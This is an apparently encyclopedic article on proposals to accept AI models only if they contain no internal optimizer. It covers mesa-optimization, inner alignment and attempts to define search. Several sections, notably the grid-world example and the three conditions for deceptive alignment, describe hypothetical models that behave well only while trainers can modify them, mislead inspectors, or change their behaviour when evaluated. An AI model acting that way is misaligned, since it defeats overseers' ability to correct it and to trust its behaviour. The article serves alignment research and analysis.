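# Ruling out internal search as a condition for accepting AI models

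## The condition and where it came from

Ruling out internal search is a proposed safety condition for AI models, under which a developer would accept a trained model only if it contains no internal optimizer. An internal optimizer is a learned process that generates options, scores them against a criterion of its own and picks those that score well. The proposal belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, and its main statements date from 2019 and 2020. It is motivated by the concern that the scoring criterion functions as a goal, and that training can produce a criterion that differs from the one the developers intended. Much alignment research looks for ways to give models the right criterion, but a developer applying this condition would accept only models that have no such criterion.

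### Networks, training and forward passes

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by the strength of that connection, called a weight, then adds up the results and uses the sum to compute its own output. The weights normally stay fixed after training, while the neurons' outputs, called activations, change with each input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, gives the example of an image network whose first layers pick out edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects, though nobody programs these features by hand.

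The weights come from training. Developers choose a loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are bad, and run the network on examples. A procedure called gradient descent then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. It moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The result is a very long list of weights with which the network does well on the examples. The developers know what they selected the network to do, but they can't tell from that alone how it does it.

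A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. In a language model, each forward pass yields one token, which is a word or a piece of one. The program adds the token to the text and runs the network again. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report* shows two systems working on a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. The one without a chain of thought wrongly answers that it is a sugar cube. The other proposes a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares them with the clues and chooses the beans. Its chain of thought is a small search that anyone can read. The condition is about search that a network might carry out in its activations, where there is no text to read.

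### The learned optimizer

The idea that training might produce an optimizer is older than its present name. Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, an encyclopedia entry that the Alignment Forum's *mesa optimization* page dates to "probably" 2016, took natural selection as its model. Selection optimized DNA for making copies of itself, and in one case pushed hard enough to produce brains, which do optimizing of their own and whose goals no longer track the copying of DNA. The entry asked for at least one of four safeguards wherever anyone applies optimization pressure:

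- The pressure is knowably too weak to create a new optimizer.
- The thing under pressure is too limited to hold one (the entry's example is a three-layer network without loops and with fewer than a trillion neurons).
- The AI doing the optimizing understands the problem well enough to avoid creating separate reasoning systems.
- Any subordinate systems it does create share all its goals and safety properties.

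The choice between excluding optimizers and aligning them already existed, since weak pressure and limited systems are ways to avoid producing an optimizer, and shared goals are a way to align one.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, June 2019) became the standard treatment. It dropped the word "daemon" as too anthropomorphic and defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, policies, plans, strategies) for ones that score highly on an objective function the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent fits this definition because it searches through possible weights for ones with a low loss, and a planning program fits it too. A bottle cap doesn't fit because, although it keeps water in the bottle very reliably, it runs no algorithm; its designer did the optimizing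 beforehand. Similarly, most image classifiers have been optimized for accuracy by training but do not optimize anything themselves.

When training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and the model a mesa-optimizer. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", one level down instead of one level up. The base objective is whatever the training process selects for, and the mesa-objective is whatever the model's own search selects for. A mesa-optimizer is a network that implements an optimization algorithm, and they warn against picturing it as a small agent inside the network.

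The definition deliberately leaves out behaviour. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger, the paper's first-named author, faced the objection that a behavioural definition should be easier to work with, because gradient descent selects networks mostly by what they do. He replied that behaviour in training cannot distinguish a model that pursues an objective from one that follows a collection of rules of thumb and happens to give the same outputs. The two may behave completely differently on inputs that training never covered, and those are the inputs that matter for safety. But the choice creates a problem for the condition, because if being an optimizer depends on a model's internal structure, no amount of outside observation can establish that a model is not one.

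According to the 2019 paper, gradient descent might produce a model that searches internally partly because search is a compact way of behaving well. Listing every turn through one long maze takes many bits, whereas a general method for solving any maze is short. A training process that favours simple solutions might therefore find the general method even if it only ever sees one maze. Search also adapts to new situations as they arise, whereas a stored rule has to be right in advance. How strongly training favours search in practice is directly relevant to what a model without it would be unable to do.

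### How a learned objective can differ from the loss

Hubinger and colleagues separate two dangers. The first is unintended optimization, in which a model turns out to be a powerful optimizer although nobody wanted one, and may take extreme actions in pursuit of its objective. The second is a failure of inner alignment, in which the model's own objective (the mesa-objective) doesn't match the objective used to train it (the base objective). Making the base objective match what people actually want is a further problem, called outer alignment. A condition that excludes optimizers addresses the first danger directly. It also removes the second, because a model that isn't an optimizer has no mesa-objective that could be misaligned.

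The mismatch can arise because training never touches the mesa-objective directly. The paper writes the relation as a search within a search:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and π for a policy, a rule that says what to do in each situation. Given its weights, the network picks the policy that does best on its own objective, O_mesa. The training process selects weights only by how that policy scores on O_base. Training can therefore result in any O_mesa that leads to high-scoring behaviour on the training examples, regardless of the behaviour it would lead to elsewhere.

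The paper gives the example of an agent that learns to find the door in a series of mazes. Every door in training is red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may still navigate well but head for the red objects instead of the doors. The paper calls such a model pseudo-aligned. It argues that more objectives are likely to fit the training data by accident than in the intended way, which makes it hard to train a model to have the intended one.

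A sufficiently varied test would expose a pseudo-aligned model that reaches for red objects, but not a deceptively aligned one. If a model's search takes into account that it is in training, and that training will change its objective if it scores badly, the plan that scores best on its own objective may be to behave exactly as the trainers want until training ends.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of nine squares. The trainers want the agent to go to corner A, while the agent's objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and the trainers can modify the agent only after the first two. If it goes to B in the first episode, they modify it and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, they leave it alone, and it reaches B in the remaining three. The agent therefore does exactly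 what the trainers want while they can still modify it. Even an agent that could not tell which episode it was in would do best to go to B some of the time.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives three conditions for deceptive alignment, in which a model pursues the training objective only to avoid being modified. First, the model's own objective must extend across updates to its weights, since otherwise it gains nothing from protecting that objective. Second, the model must have some idea of the objective that training selects for. Third, it must expect the threat of modification to go away eventually, either because training ends or because of its own actions.

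All this was speculation in 2019, and was presented as such. The behavioural side is now much less speculative. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites growing evidence of deceptive and self-preserving behaviour in trained models, some of which can tell when they are being evaluated and adjust what they do. But evidence about behaviour does not show whether it comes from search of the kind the 2019 definition describes. A model could instead deceive because it has absorbed patterns of deception from human text.

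### Excluding optimizers instead of aligning them

On the face of it, excluding mesa-optimizers is easier than aligning them, because it only requires establishing that the model does no internal search. Aligning a mesa-optimizer requires finding its objective, understanding it and confirming that it is the right one in situations that have not come up yet.

The risk of deception strengthens the case for ruling out internal search. A capable optimizer with a bad objective may work to mislead inspectors who look for that objective. They would avoid this problem if they could make sure that no optimizer ever develops.

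Hubinger and colleagues mention another possible benefit in their conclusion. Developers rarely manage to write down an objective that captures exactly what they want. A strong optimizer given a slightly wrong objective may pursue it so far that doing so no longer does any good. Perfect inner alignment would not help, because the model would be faithfully pursuing the flawed objective. A model that does not optimize might never get that far, so some of the outer alignment problem might not need solving either. Hubinger and colleagues did not claim to know how to prevent mesa-optimizers, but they suggested that prevention may be the better plan if mesa-optimizers arise by default and there is some way to prevent them.

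### A predictor and nothing else

Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, published later in 2019, starts from adversarial training, in which one system, the adversary, looks for inputs that make a model misbehave so that the trainers can penalize the misbehaviour. A deceptive model can defeat this by behaving well until it sees a signal that the adversary cannot produce. The stock example, from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is the factorization of RSA-2048, a very large number published as a challenge to codebreakers. The adversary cannot put the factors into a training example without first finding them, but they may well turn up in the world one day. Hubinger concluded that little would work without tools for looking inside the model, and he described two schemes for using them.

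The first scheme depends on the most capable models being coherent optimizers. Developers would try to separate such a model into a world model (its representation of how things are and what leads to what), a search procedure and an objective, then check the objective directly.

"Pure world model transparency" is for the case where capable models do not have to be optimizers. Developers would try to train a model that has only a world model, by choosing an architecture with no other component and training it in a purely generative setting, where its task is to predict or reproduce data and never to achieve a result. They would use inspection tools to verify that it had learned only a world model and no optimization procedure, and they would reward it during training for being easy to inspect.

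Training a network purely to predict does not guarantee that it will do nothing else, so confirming that it does no search requires inspecting the network itself. Much of the data people would want to predict comes from people, who plan. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) points out that a network able to reason about human choices may need machinery for weighing options, and could reuse that machinery to make choices of its own.

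A model that only predicts does not act, so Hubinger's scheme needs a person to turn its knowledge into action. He took this idea from Chris Olah, a researcher known for his work on what neural networks learn internally. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which Hubinger wrote after long exchanges with Olah but presented as his own reading of Olah's views, calls the idea microscope AI. People would train a predictive model on a body of data, examine it with interpretability tools (tools for working out what goes on inside a network), and learn from what they found. Where Google Translate gives its users translations, a microscope would give them access to all the knowledge of language that the network had to acquire in order to translate. The purpose is to learn from the network rather than to use its output, and people decide what to do with what they have learned.

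The following year, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) included microscope AI and gave it an explicit condition of acceptance. Developers train the predictor while using transparency tools to verify that "the model isn't performing any optimization", and they stop if they see any. They extract knowledge from the model only if it passes this check. The condition excludes even harmless optimization and optimization with a good objective; the proposal relies on "avoiding all mesa-optimization" for inner alignment.

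Some researchers still hope to get the knowledge without the agent, but the best-developed current version of this idea relies much less on inspection. Bengio's group first described its "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as a system that estimates the probabilities of answers to questions and has no persistent goals. In the 2026 paper, the group proposes training a Predictor to approximate the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign given a fixed body of data. Training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the effects of releasing a prediction into the world never influence the choice of weights. Bengio and colleagues prove, under assumptions about training and about how rare dangerous Predictors are, that training has only a small probability of producing a dangerous one. The proof does not cover harm from honest mistakes or misuse.

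This condition differs from Hubinger's. It requires that the Predictor have no stake in what its predictions bring about, but does not specify whether the Predictor may generate and compare candidates. The design includes a component that proposes intermediate statements, much as a chain of thought does, for the Predictor to evaluate and average over. An inspector told to reject anything resembling search might well object to that component. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also treats agency as something that "comes in degrees", which fits awkwardly with a test that a model either passes or fails.

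### What a good condition has to achieve

Around 2020, Hubinger also worked out in general terms what any such condition would need to do. The aim is to keep a catastrophic property, such as deceptive alignment, from ever arising, by checking for something else that rules it out. He uses three yes-or-no properties of a model M. S(M) is true if the model is safe, in the weak sense that it lacks the catastrophic property; making it good at its job is left to ordinary training. A(M) is true if the model is acceptable, meaning that it satisfies the condition under consideration, here the absence of internal search. O_A(M) is true if the overseer judges the model acceptable. The overseer is whatever does the checking, from engineers with inspection tools to an AI-assisted system. O_A(M) can be true when A(M) is false, because the overseer may fail to find internal search that is present.

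He then lists six things to want from A:

1. **Basic acceptability.** Every acceptable model is safe: A(M) implies S(M).
2. **Basic oversight.** If a model is safe and the overseer judges it acceptable, then it really is acceptable: S(M) and O_A(M) together imply A(M).
3. **Buffer.** No single step of training can take a model from the region where all three properties hold to a catastrophic one.
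4. **Oversight gradient.** Among models that are safe but fail the condition or the check, training always pushes away from the catastrophic ones.
5. **Performance competitiveness.** The best model that passes is not much worse than the best safe model of any kind.
6. **Training competitiveness.** Adding the check does not make training much harder.

He also notes that training must not begin with a catastrophic model, but he leaves this requirement off the list because it is unrelated to the choice of A.

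The second item requires the overseer to be right only about safe models. Hubinger did not want to depend on an overseer that no deceptive model could fool, so he assumed nothing about what happens when the overseer inspects a deceptive model. For the same reason, he would check for a precursor to deception rather than deception itself. A model that is not deceptive today may become so later, and training against the deception that an overseer does catch may only teach the model to hide it better.

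Three yes-or-no properties allow eight combinations, and the two basic conditions rule out three. The remaining five are listed below, with A standing for the absence of internal search.

| Safe (S) | Acceptable (A) | Judged acceptable (O_A) | What the model is like |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | No search, and the overseer is satisfied of it |
| yes | yes | no | No search, but the overseer is not satisfied |
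| yes | no | no | Harmless search, and the overseer does not pass it |
| no | no | no | Dangerous search, and the overseer does not pass it |
| no | no | yes | Dangerous search that the overseer misses |

Developers would deploy only models from the top row. They would have to give up the models in the next two rows, even though those are safe too. These two rows are also meant to be a buffer between good models and dangerous ones. Hubinger therefore wants them to be large, so that the buffer is wide, and to contain nothing much better than the top row, so that developers give up little usefulness.

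On the first item, "no internal search" does well against deceptive alignment, almost by definition. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) define a deceptively aligned model as a kind of mesa-optimizer, so a model with no optimizer in it cannot be one. But the condition rules out the scheming that people fear only if that scheming needs explicit search. In a footnote, they concede that they do not know whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. The definition gives no assurance against catastrophes that do not come from deception.

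Hubinger's own leading choice for A was myopia. As he explains it in the 2020 overview, a myopic model chooses its output by some fixed standard, such as closeness to what a certain group of people would answer, while a non-myopic model chooses its output by the consequences. A myopic model can still search. It could compare a thousand possible answers, provided it ranked them by the fixed standard and not by what they would lead to. Myopia is therefore the more permissive condition, and presumably the easier one to satisfy. For another of the eleven proposals, an AI confined to science and mathematics problems, Hubinger offers a choice between preventing all mesa-optimization and making sure that any that occurs is myopic. "No internal optimizer" was thus always one of a few candidate conditions, the strictest of them and probably the easiest to state.

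### Optimizers that make optimizers

The most direct case for the strict option came from Peter Barnett's *Alignment Problems All the Way Down*, which repeats the reasoning about gradient descent one level down. Gradient descent may produce an optimizer whose objective differs from its own. That optimizer may then create another, and nothing guarantees that the objective survives the second transfer any better than the first.

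In Barnett's maze example, the trainers want the agent to reach the exit. The exit is always at position (10, 10), so the agent learns to head for that position. To find a route, it sets up a further procedure that tries to get as far as possible from the origin. Each objective approximates the one above it reasonably well, but the last is only loosely related to reaching an exit. Barnett therefore argued that even a perfectly aligned mesa-optimizer does not guarantee safety, and that it would be better to have no mesa-optimizers at all. He added that preventing them already seemed to be the most common view of how to avoid catastrophic failures of inner alignment.

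Barnett acknowledged the argument's weak points. An optimizer competent enough to build another has good reason not to build one that works against it, and an incompetent one can't build any, so the danger is limited to systems that can create an optimizer but can't yet control it. Barnett also doubted that any of this would happen inside the network's own weights. He thought it most likely where people let a model write and run its own programs, which was fairly unusual when he wrote but is now routine for AI agents that do software engineering.

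That last point counts against his conclusion as much as for it. A model with no internal search could still write a search program, and if that program is the dangerous optimizer, inspecting the model's weights will not find it. One reader of the post objected that planning is itself learned optimization and that powerful AI cannot do without it. Another agreed that it would be hard to get aligned optimizers to pass on their alignment, but saw no reason to think that avoiding all optimizers would be much easier.

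In a note added to the top of the post in 2023, Barnett called it "pretty confused and confusing", although he thought it came close to a real problem about how one agent can safely delegate to another. He no longer thought avoiding mesa-optimizers was a coherent goal, and said it "just sounds like never building powerful AI".

This is one author's change of mind, stated in a few lines without an argument, so it doesn't refute anything. But it identifies two of the three questions that anyone proposing the condition has to answer.

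The condition may not be well defined. In 2020, Hubinger called it an open question whether optimization and modelling can be told apart, since a world model that can be used to identify an agent's best action has presumably had to find that action somehow. Models that meet the condition may also be uncompetitive. Olah, who came up with the idea of the microscope, agreed that microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents. Barnett's note does not discuss whether anyone can check the condition, but the 2019 paper does. According to that paper, it would be hard to tell whether any given model was an optimizer, because interpretability was so limited and there was no precise general definition of an optimizer.

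## Deciding what counts as internal search

Anyone who accepts or rejects models on this condition needs a definition of search that can be used to decide whether an actual computation counts. The structural definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* requires options, scores, selection and an explicit objective. A chess program that tries out moves and rates the resulting positions has all of these, while a bottle cap has none. Most trained networks fall somewhere in between, and researchers have proposed several other definitions.

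### Definitions based on results

One alternative is to ignore the inside of a system and look at what it achieves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), proposed a formula for this. Rank all the outcomes that could have happened by how much the system prefers them, and count those at least as good as the one that did happen. The smaller their share of the total, the more optimization took place:

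optimization power in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

If only one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the actual one, the optimization power is 10 bits. To use the formula on a network, an inspector would have to know how the network ranks outcomes and how likely each outcome would be without optimization.

Yudkowsky also requires that no better description of the system avoids talk of optimization. A coin that always lands heads, for example, can be described without saying that it wants to land heads. He notes that this requirement depends more on the observer's knowledge than on the system, since a powerful enough mind could predict a human being the way an engineer predicts a machine. That makes it a poor basis for an acceptance test, because the better inspectors understood a network's mechanism, the less reason they would have to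 call it an optimizer, even though it would be just as dangerous.

Under a simpler kind of behavioural definition, a system optimizes for a goal if the goal would be less fully achieved with the system missing or randomly scrambled. The researcher Daniel Filan produced counterexamples in both directions. The bottle cap meets the definition, since the water would escape without it. So does his liver, which would count as optimizing his bank balance because he couldn't earn money without it. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes the opposite case, in which Filan plays Go, choosing moves by imagining where they lead, while the Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, so by this definition he is not optimizing to win, although he obviously is.

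Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) gives the best-developed behavioural definition. It defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set of starting states, even if something disturbs it on the way. Its first example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, starting from a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce an error. If someone overwrites the guess with another number while the program is running, it will still arrive at 1.414, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like this.

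By this standard, a ball rolling into a valley is an optimizing system, and so are a growing tree and a building site with its builders. Colliding billiard balls are not, because moving one changes where they all end up. The bottle cap isn't one either, since a water molecule that gets out of the bottle has no tendency to go back in. Filan thinks the definition also classifies his Go player correctly, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent.

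But Flint's definition applies to whole systems, and the condition is about one part, the model. Flint considers it a mistake to ask whether the liver does the optimizing, like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. An inspector who has only a model's weights therefore can't apply the definition without first deciding what surroundings to include. Flint says that a face-recognition network that is feed-forward (its layers run once, in order) is an AI system but not an optimizing system. The same network attached to a door lock or a weapon would be part of a different system, and that system might be an optimizing one.

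Applying the idea to the steps of a computation doesn't work well either. *Searching for Search* (Kees and Janus, 2022) points out that an image classifier narrows an enormous variety of pictures, layer by layer, to a single label. It moves towards a small target, but this isn't the kind of optimization that worries anyone. Conversely, a commenter on Flint's definition observed that a program can find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by algebra, solving directly for where the slope is zero. Most people would call that optimization, yet there may be no intermediate guess to disturb. *Defining optimization*, an undated overview, lists two further problems with behavioural definitions. Any system can be described as aiming at exactly the state it ended up in, and very simple systems qualify as optimizers as soon as they settle into a stable state.

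### Selection and control

The 2019 paper's definition avoids these problems because it depends on what happens inside the system, but Abram Demski argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people use "optimization" to mean both selection and control, and that the definition covers only selection. A selection process can construct any of its options, get feedback on how good each one is and try again, and only its final output matters. A control process gets a single run, so every adjustment it makes on the way counts. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly ten routes and keep the best.

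Demski compares five cases:

- A bottle cap does its job without sensing or moving anything.
- A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it by a fixed rule.
- A plant is like a very complex thermostat. It achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings, but no part of it represents a target.
- A guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and still calculate its course from formulas, without comparing alternatives. (Demski was not sure how real missiles do it.)
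- A chess program has to play each game well move by move, which is a control task, and it does this by running a selection process over possible moves.

Only the chess program meets the 2019 definition, although Demski thinks systems become agent-like earlier in the list. The missile is the awkward case for the condition because it acts on an objective and a model of the world but still passes, since it does no searching. In the comments, Demski added that such learned controllers might be quite simple, and might survive a method designed to eliminate mesa-optimizers, because they spend no processing power on search.

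One of the 2019 paper's authors replied that the reason to concentrate on selection is that a selector given a very different input will still pick something that scores well on its objective, while a controller seems more likely to just stop working. This would justify a ban on search in particular, since the danger comes from models that stay competent in new situations while pursuing the wrong thing. But the author had "fairly low confidence" in the argument and accepted that a system might behave coherently across a very wide range of inputs without doing any selection. In the same comment, the author named the vagueness of all these concepts as their biggest worry about whether concerns about mesa-optimizers are legitimate.

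Demski tried to distinguish sharply between selection and control but didn't succeed. Perfect feedback doesn't distinguish them, because gradient descent is a selection process that works with noisy feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Selection can't be defined as a process that happens offline, where only the end result matters, because natural selection runs on living populations. Demski ended by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. If so, the condition requires an inspector to analyse the model from the inside, and the inspector can't pass it just because it also makes sense as a controller.

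Another commenter thought Demski had the relationship backwards, and that people search only when they don't know how their actions affect the result. To heat a hot tub from 60°F to 102°F, nobody needs to try different sequences of on and off, because people already know it's best to leave the heater on until the water is warm enough. A network that doesn't search may therefore have already learned the answers in training.

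### Direct and amortised optimization

Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* (2022), made this into a distinction of its own. A direct optimizer works out a response to each new situation by looking for whatever scores best on some objective. An amortised one learned a mapping from situations to good responses during training, and at run time it only applies that mapping. In symbols, with s for the situation, a for an action and U for the objective:

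direct: a = argmax over a of U(a, s)

amortised: a = f(s), where training has already fitted f to many examples

"Amortised" is used as in accounting, because the large amount of computation needed for training is spread over every later use. Millidge puts almost all of modern machine learning in this category, including language models and image classifiers.

A direct optimizer and an amortised policy should fail differently. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can search deeper and find a response unlike anything it has produced before. An amortised policy's behaviour in an unfamiliar situation depends on how well its learned mapping generalizes, and Millidge expects that behaviour to stay fairly close to the training data. This is a better argument for the condition than the 2019 definition alone, because it identifies what a ban on search would protect against, namely new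 behaviour that the model computes on the spot.

Real systems mix direct and amortized optimization. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, searches through continuations, but learned networks suggest which moves to look at and estimate how good a position is, so the search doesn't have to play every line to the end. People also do both, according to research Millidge cites. They respond out of habit when a task is familiar or they are under mental load, and plan when the task is new and they have the energy. A 2023 reply, *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, therefore treats the two as ends of a spectrum. This is a problem for a pass-or-fail condition because someone has to decide how much direct optimization is too much.

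A commenter on that reply raised a harder problem. A language model set to temperature 0 also takes an argmax, because its options are the tokens in its vocabulary and it selects the one with the highest score. A loose enough reading of the condition would reject every language model. The obvious answer is that the scores come directly from the learned mapping, and this last step doesn't check what choosing a token would lead to.

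But that answer doesn't settle every case. In Q-learning, a standard method for training game-playing agents, a network estimates how much reward would eventually follow from each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Millidge classes this as amortised because the network learned the estimates in training and doesn't work them out by looking ahead. Yet the agent still chooses among actions by their expected consequences. It passes if the condition excludes only comparisons that the model works out by looking ahead, but fails if the condition excludes any comparison of consequences.

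Millidge describes a mesa-optimizer as a direct optimizer that forms inside an amortised one, because for some problems the best way to give the right answer is to actually solve them. It could form within a single forward pass, or across several if earlier passes leave information in the text for later ones to use. Another commenter on the 2023 reply found "direct optimizer" almost impossible to tell apart from "mesa-optimizer". The two are close, but Millidge's version does not require a separately stored objective, which is the requirement that has caused the most trouble.

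### Whether people would count as optimizers

Humans are the usual example of a mesa-optimizer, with natural selection as the base optimizer. But Matthew Barnett (not the Peter Barnett of the previous section) argued in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019) that humans don't meet the definition. Most human decisions come from habit and rules of thumb. When people do compare alternatives, Barnett suggested, they usually consider three or four at most, so most of the effort goes into coming up with those few. He also doubted that the brain contains anything like an explicit objective function that somebody could extract.

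If dangerous, capable humans aren't optimizers, then a system need not be an optimizer to be dangerous. Barnett also gives an artificial example, a maze game with keys and chests in which going to the nearest key is a good way to earn reward. A simple feed-forward network can learn to move towards a key if it sees one and otherwise follow the wall. The only selection takes place in the last step, when the program picks the move with the highest output. In a maze where keys are no longer useful, the network would still collect them, which is the failure that the theory of mesa-optimizers is supposed to explain. Barnett prefers the term "malign generalization", meaning that a model does something harmful in new situations, whatever the mechanism.

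Some replies defended the definition. One commenter pointed out that the September 11 attackers must have searched through possible plans for one that served their aim. Barnett answered that such deliberate planning may well qualify, but that he had meant ordinary human behaviour, such as walking around, looking for food and doing a job.

Another commenter thought this was the wrong comparison, and asked the reader to imagine designing a prison for three people. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol reads, exercises and makes friends, and would leave only if she came across an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour studying the guards and planning his escape. Bob's psychology is much closer to Carol's, but for the prison architect he is like Alice. Five security layers that each work 90 per cent of the time will hold Carol 99.999 per cent of the time,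 because she would have to get lucky five times, but Bob will look for a situation in which all five fail together.

The prison example answers half of Barnett's objection. It shows that search can explain only a small share of what a model does and still be enough to make it dangerous, so the condition has to cover any search that makes a real difference to behaviour, not only search that explains most of it. People clearly count as searchers by that standard. The example doesn't answer the other half of the objection. Nobody has found an explicit objective function in the human brain, and a condition that rules out only search with an explicit objective might let a human-like planner through.

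A further comment on the same post separates three levels of concern. The broadest is that a model might generalize badly in any way. The middle level is that it might make sense to describe the model as pursuing the wrong goal. The narrowest is that the model might contain an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function. The commenter worried mainly about the middle level, and thought that most readers of the 2019 paper came to worry about the narrowest. The condition also targets the narrowest level, partly because it is the only one an inspector could hope to recognize by looking at a mechanism.

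### Search that does not list its options

Even if everyone agreed that search is what matters, they would still have to define it. Kees and Janus, who worked on the question at the AI safety company Conjecture, found that they couldn't say what search is. Some algorithms are clear cases, such as Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of possible moves by sampling. People disagree about others, such as evolution and gradient descent. The clear cases all reduce a large space of candidates to one that meets some criterion. Going from 2ᴺ candidates to one takes N bits of optimization, which can come from several places.

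A better description of the problem can narrow a search before it begins. Strong chess players remember positions from real games far better than beginners do because they see familiar groups of pieces as single units, an advantage that disappears when the pieces are placed at random. These units leave out most possible arrangements, so strong players have already ruled out much of the search before they consider any move. A network that searched in such a compressed space might never represent a candidate move in a form that an inspector would recognize.

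A search can also consider constraints on a solution instead of solutions themselves. Someone planning a long journey knows that they will need a flight and a way to get to the airport, almost regardless of the destination. A chess player might look for threats that any good plan must deal with. This kind of search may never refer to the final goal, and an inspector who looks for a list of complete plans with scores would miss it.

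Kees and Janus have a similar worry about the objective. In a hand-written program, the objective has a known form and place, such as the function that evaluates a chess position. In a learned search, it might be spread over several subgoals, each in its own internal vocabulary, and they say that nobody knows what form it would take or how it would connect to the rest of the process. They also think that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, might not learn textbook search at all. One reason is that each layer has its own weights, so a routine that the search needs five times in one forward pass would have to be learned five times.

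In *Searching for Searching for Search*, Hudson looks for a better definition of search and ends up doubting that there is one. The paper breaks search down into ten possible substeps, including generating options, eliminating them, scoring them, merging several into one and splitting one into several. Different algorithms use different substeps. One may generate options at random and build on the best, while gradient descent keeps modifying a single option. Binary search starts with all the options and discards half at each step. In a search for a number between 1 and 1,000, the first step discards about 500 candidates without considering them individually.

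To cover all of these, Hudson defines internal search roughly as a process that generates initial sets of options (actions, outcomes or points in between), repeatedly uses them to generate new sets, and stops when it has chosen a single action. Hudson writes of this definition, "The only problem with it is that it's useless." It includes everything it should, but it doesn't make clear what to look for in a network. A narrower definition would make this clearer, but it might miss whatever kind of search a particular network has learned.

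Search also can't be cleanly separated from control. A forward pass has a fixed number of steps, so a network can't run a search of unlimited length and has to approximate one with a series of heuristics. Hudson concludes that selection and control are both "variations on a pile of heuristics", and that if identifying search is important, identifying a controller that imitates it is equally important. Some of these heuristics might compare options two at a time without any overall ranking. In that case the search has no consistent objective, and finding it would not reveal the model's goal.

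Hudson suggests looking for the substeps instead, since "evaluating" is easier to define than "searching". That is more useful for research than for deciding whether to accept a model. Evidence that a network scores options is a reason to suspect search, but failing to find one particular substep doesn't rule it out. The two posts argue conceptually and report no experiments, so they don't show that networks actually search in such unfamiliar ways. Their arguments do show that the condition could miss search it is meant to exclude if "options, scores, selection" is taken to mean a visible list of candidates.

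### A regression problem solved in a forward pass

The opposite mistake would be to exclude too much. A well-studied case is in-context learning, in which language models can learn from examples in their input without any change to their weights. One explanation is that the forward pass runs an optimization algorithm on those examples. The simplest version is small enough to work through by hand.

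Suppose the input contains pairs of numbers (x_i, y_i), followed by a new x for which the network has to predict y. A natural approach is to fit a rule y = wx. Half the summed squared error of this rule is

L(w) = ½ Σ (w x_i − y_i)²

and its slope is Σ (w x_i − y_i) x_i. At w = 0 the slope is −Σ y_i x_i. One step of gradient descent moves w against the slope by an amount that depends on the learning rate η, which gives

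w = η Σ y_i x_i

Take the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) with η = 0.2. The sum is 2×1 + 4×2 = 10, so w = 2. The error L drops from 10 to 0, and the prediction at x = 3 is 6. (A single step reaches the exact answer here because 0.2 happens to be the ideal learning rate for these two points. With η = 0.1 it would stop at w = 1 and predict 3.)

Attention is the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier tokens. Each earlier token supplies a key and a value, and the current token supplies a query. The layer multiplies every value by how well its key matches the query and adds up the results. Standard attention first turns the matches into weights that sum to 1, and linear attention skips that step. Let the x_i be the keys, the y_i the values and the new x the query, and let the layer scale its output by η. It then computes

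η Σ y_i (x_i × x) = 0.2 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 0.2 × 30 = 6

This is necessarily the same prediction, because (η Σ y_i x_i) × x and η Σ y_i (x_i × x) are the same sum with the brackets moved. The layer never computes w separately.

Whether this is search depends heavily on how we describe it. We can describe the layer as gradient descent, which improves a candidate rule according to an objective, or as attention, which adds up stored answers weighted by similarity. The layer never compares two values of w. The calculation also doesn't determine the objective. If we replace the squared error with −Σ y_i w x_i, which only rewards predictions for being large in the same direction as the answers, the slope is −10 for every w, so one step from zero with η = 0.2 still gives w = 2. But squared error has its minimum at w = 2, while the other function keeps falling as w grows. An inspector who knew every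 weight in this layer therefore could not tell which of the two it was optimizing.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) that training finds this solution. They trained a single layer of linear attention on small, newly generated regression problems, each with ten example points and its own random rule. The trained layer did as well as one step of gradient descent with a well-chosen learning rate, and its predictions were almost identical. Averaging its weights with a set they had built by hand to perform the gradient step gave a layer that worked equally well. The match also held for inputs on a different scale from those in training. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent, because they also learned to correct for the curvature of the error function.

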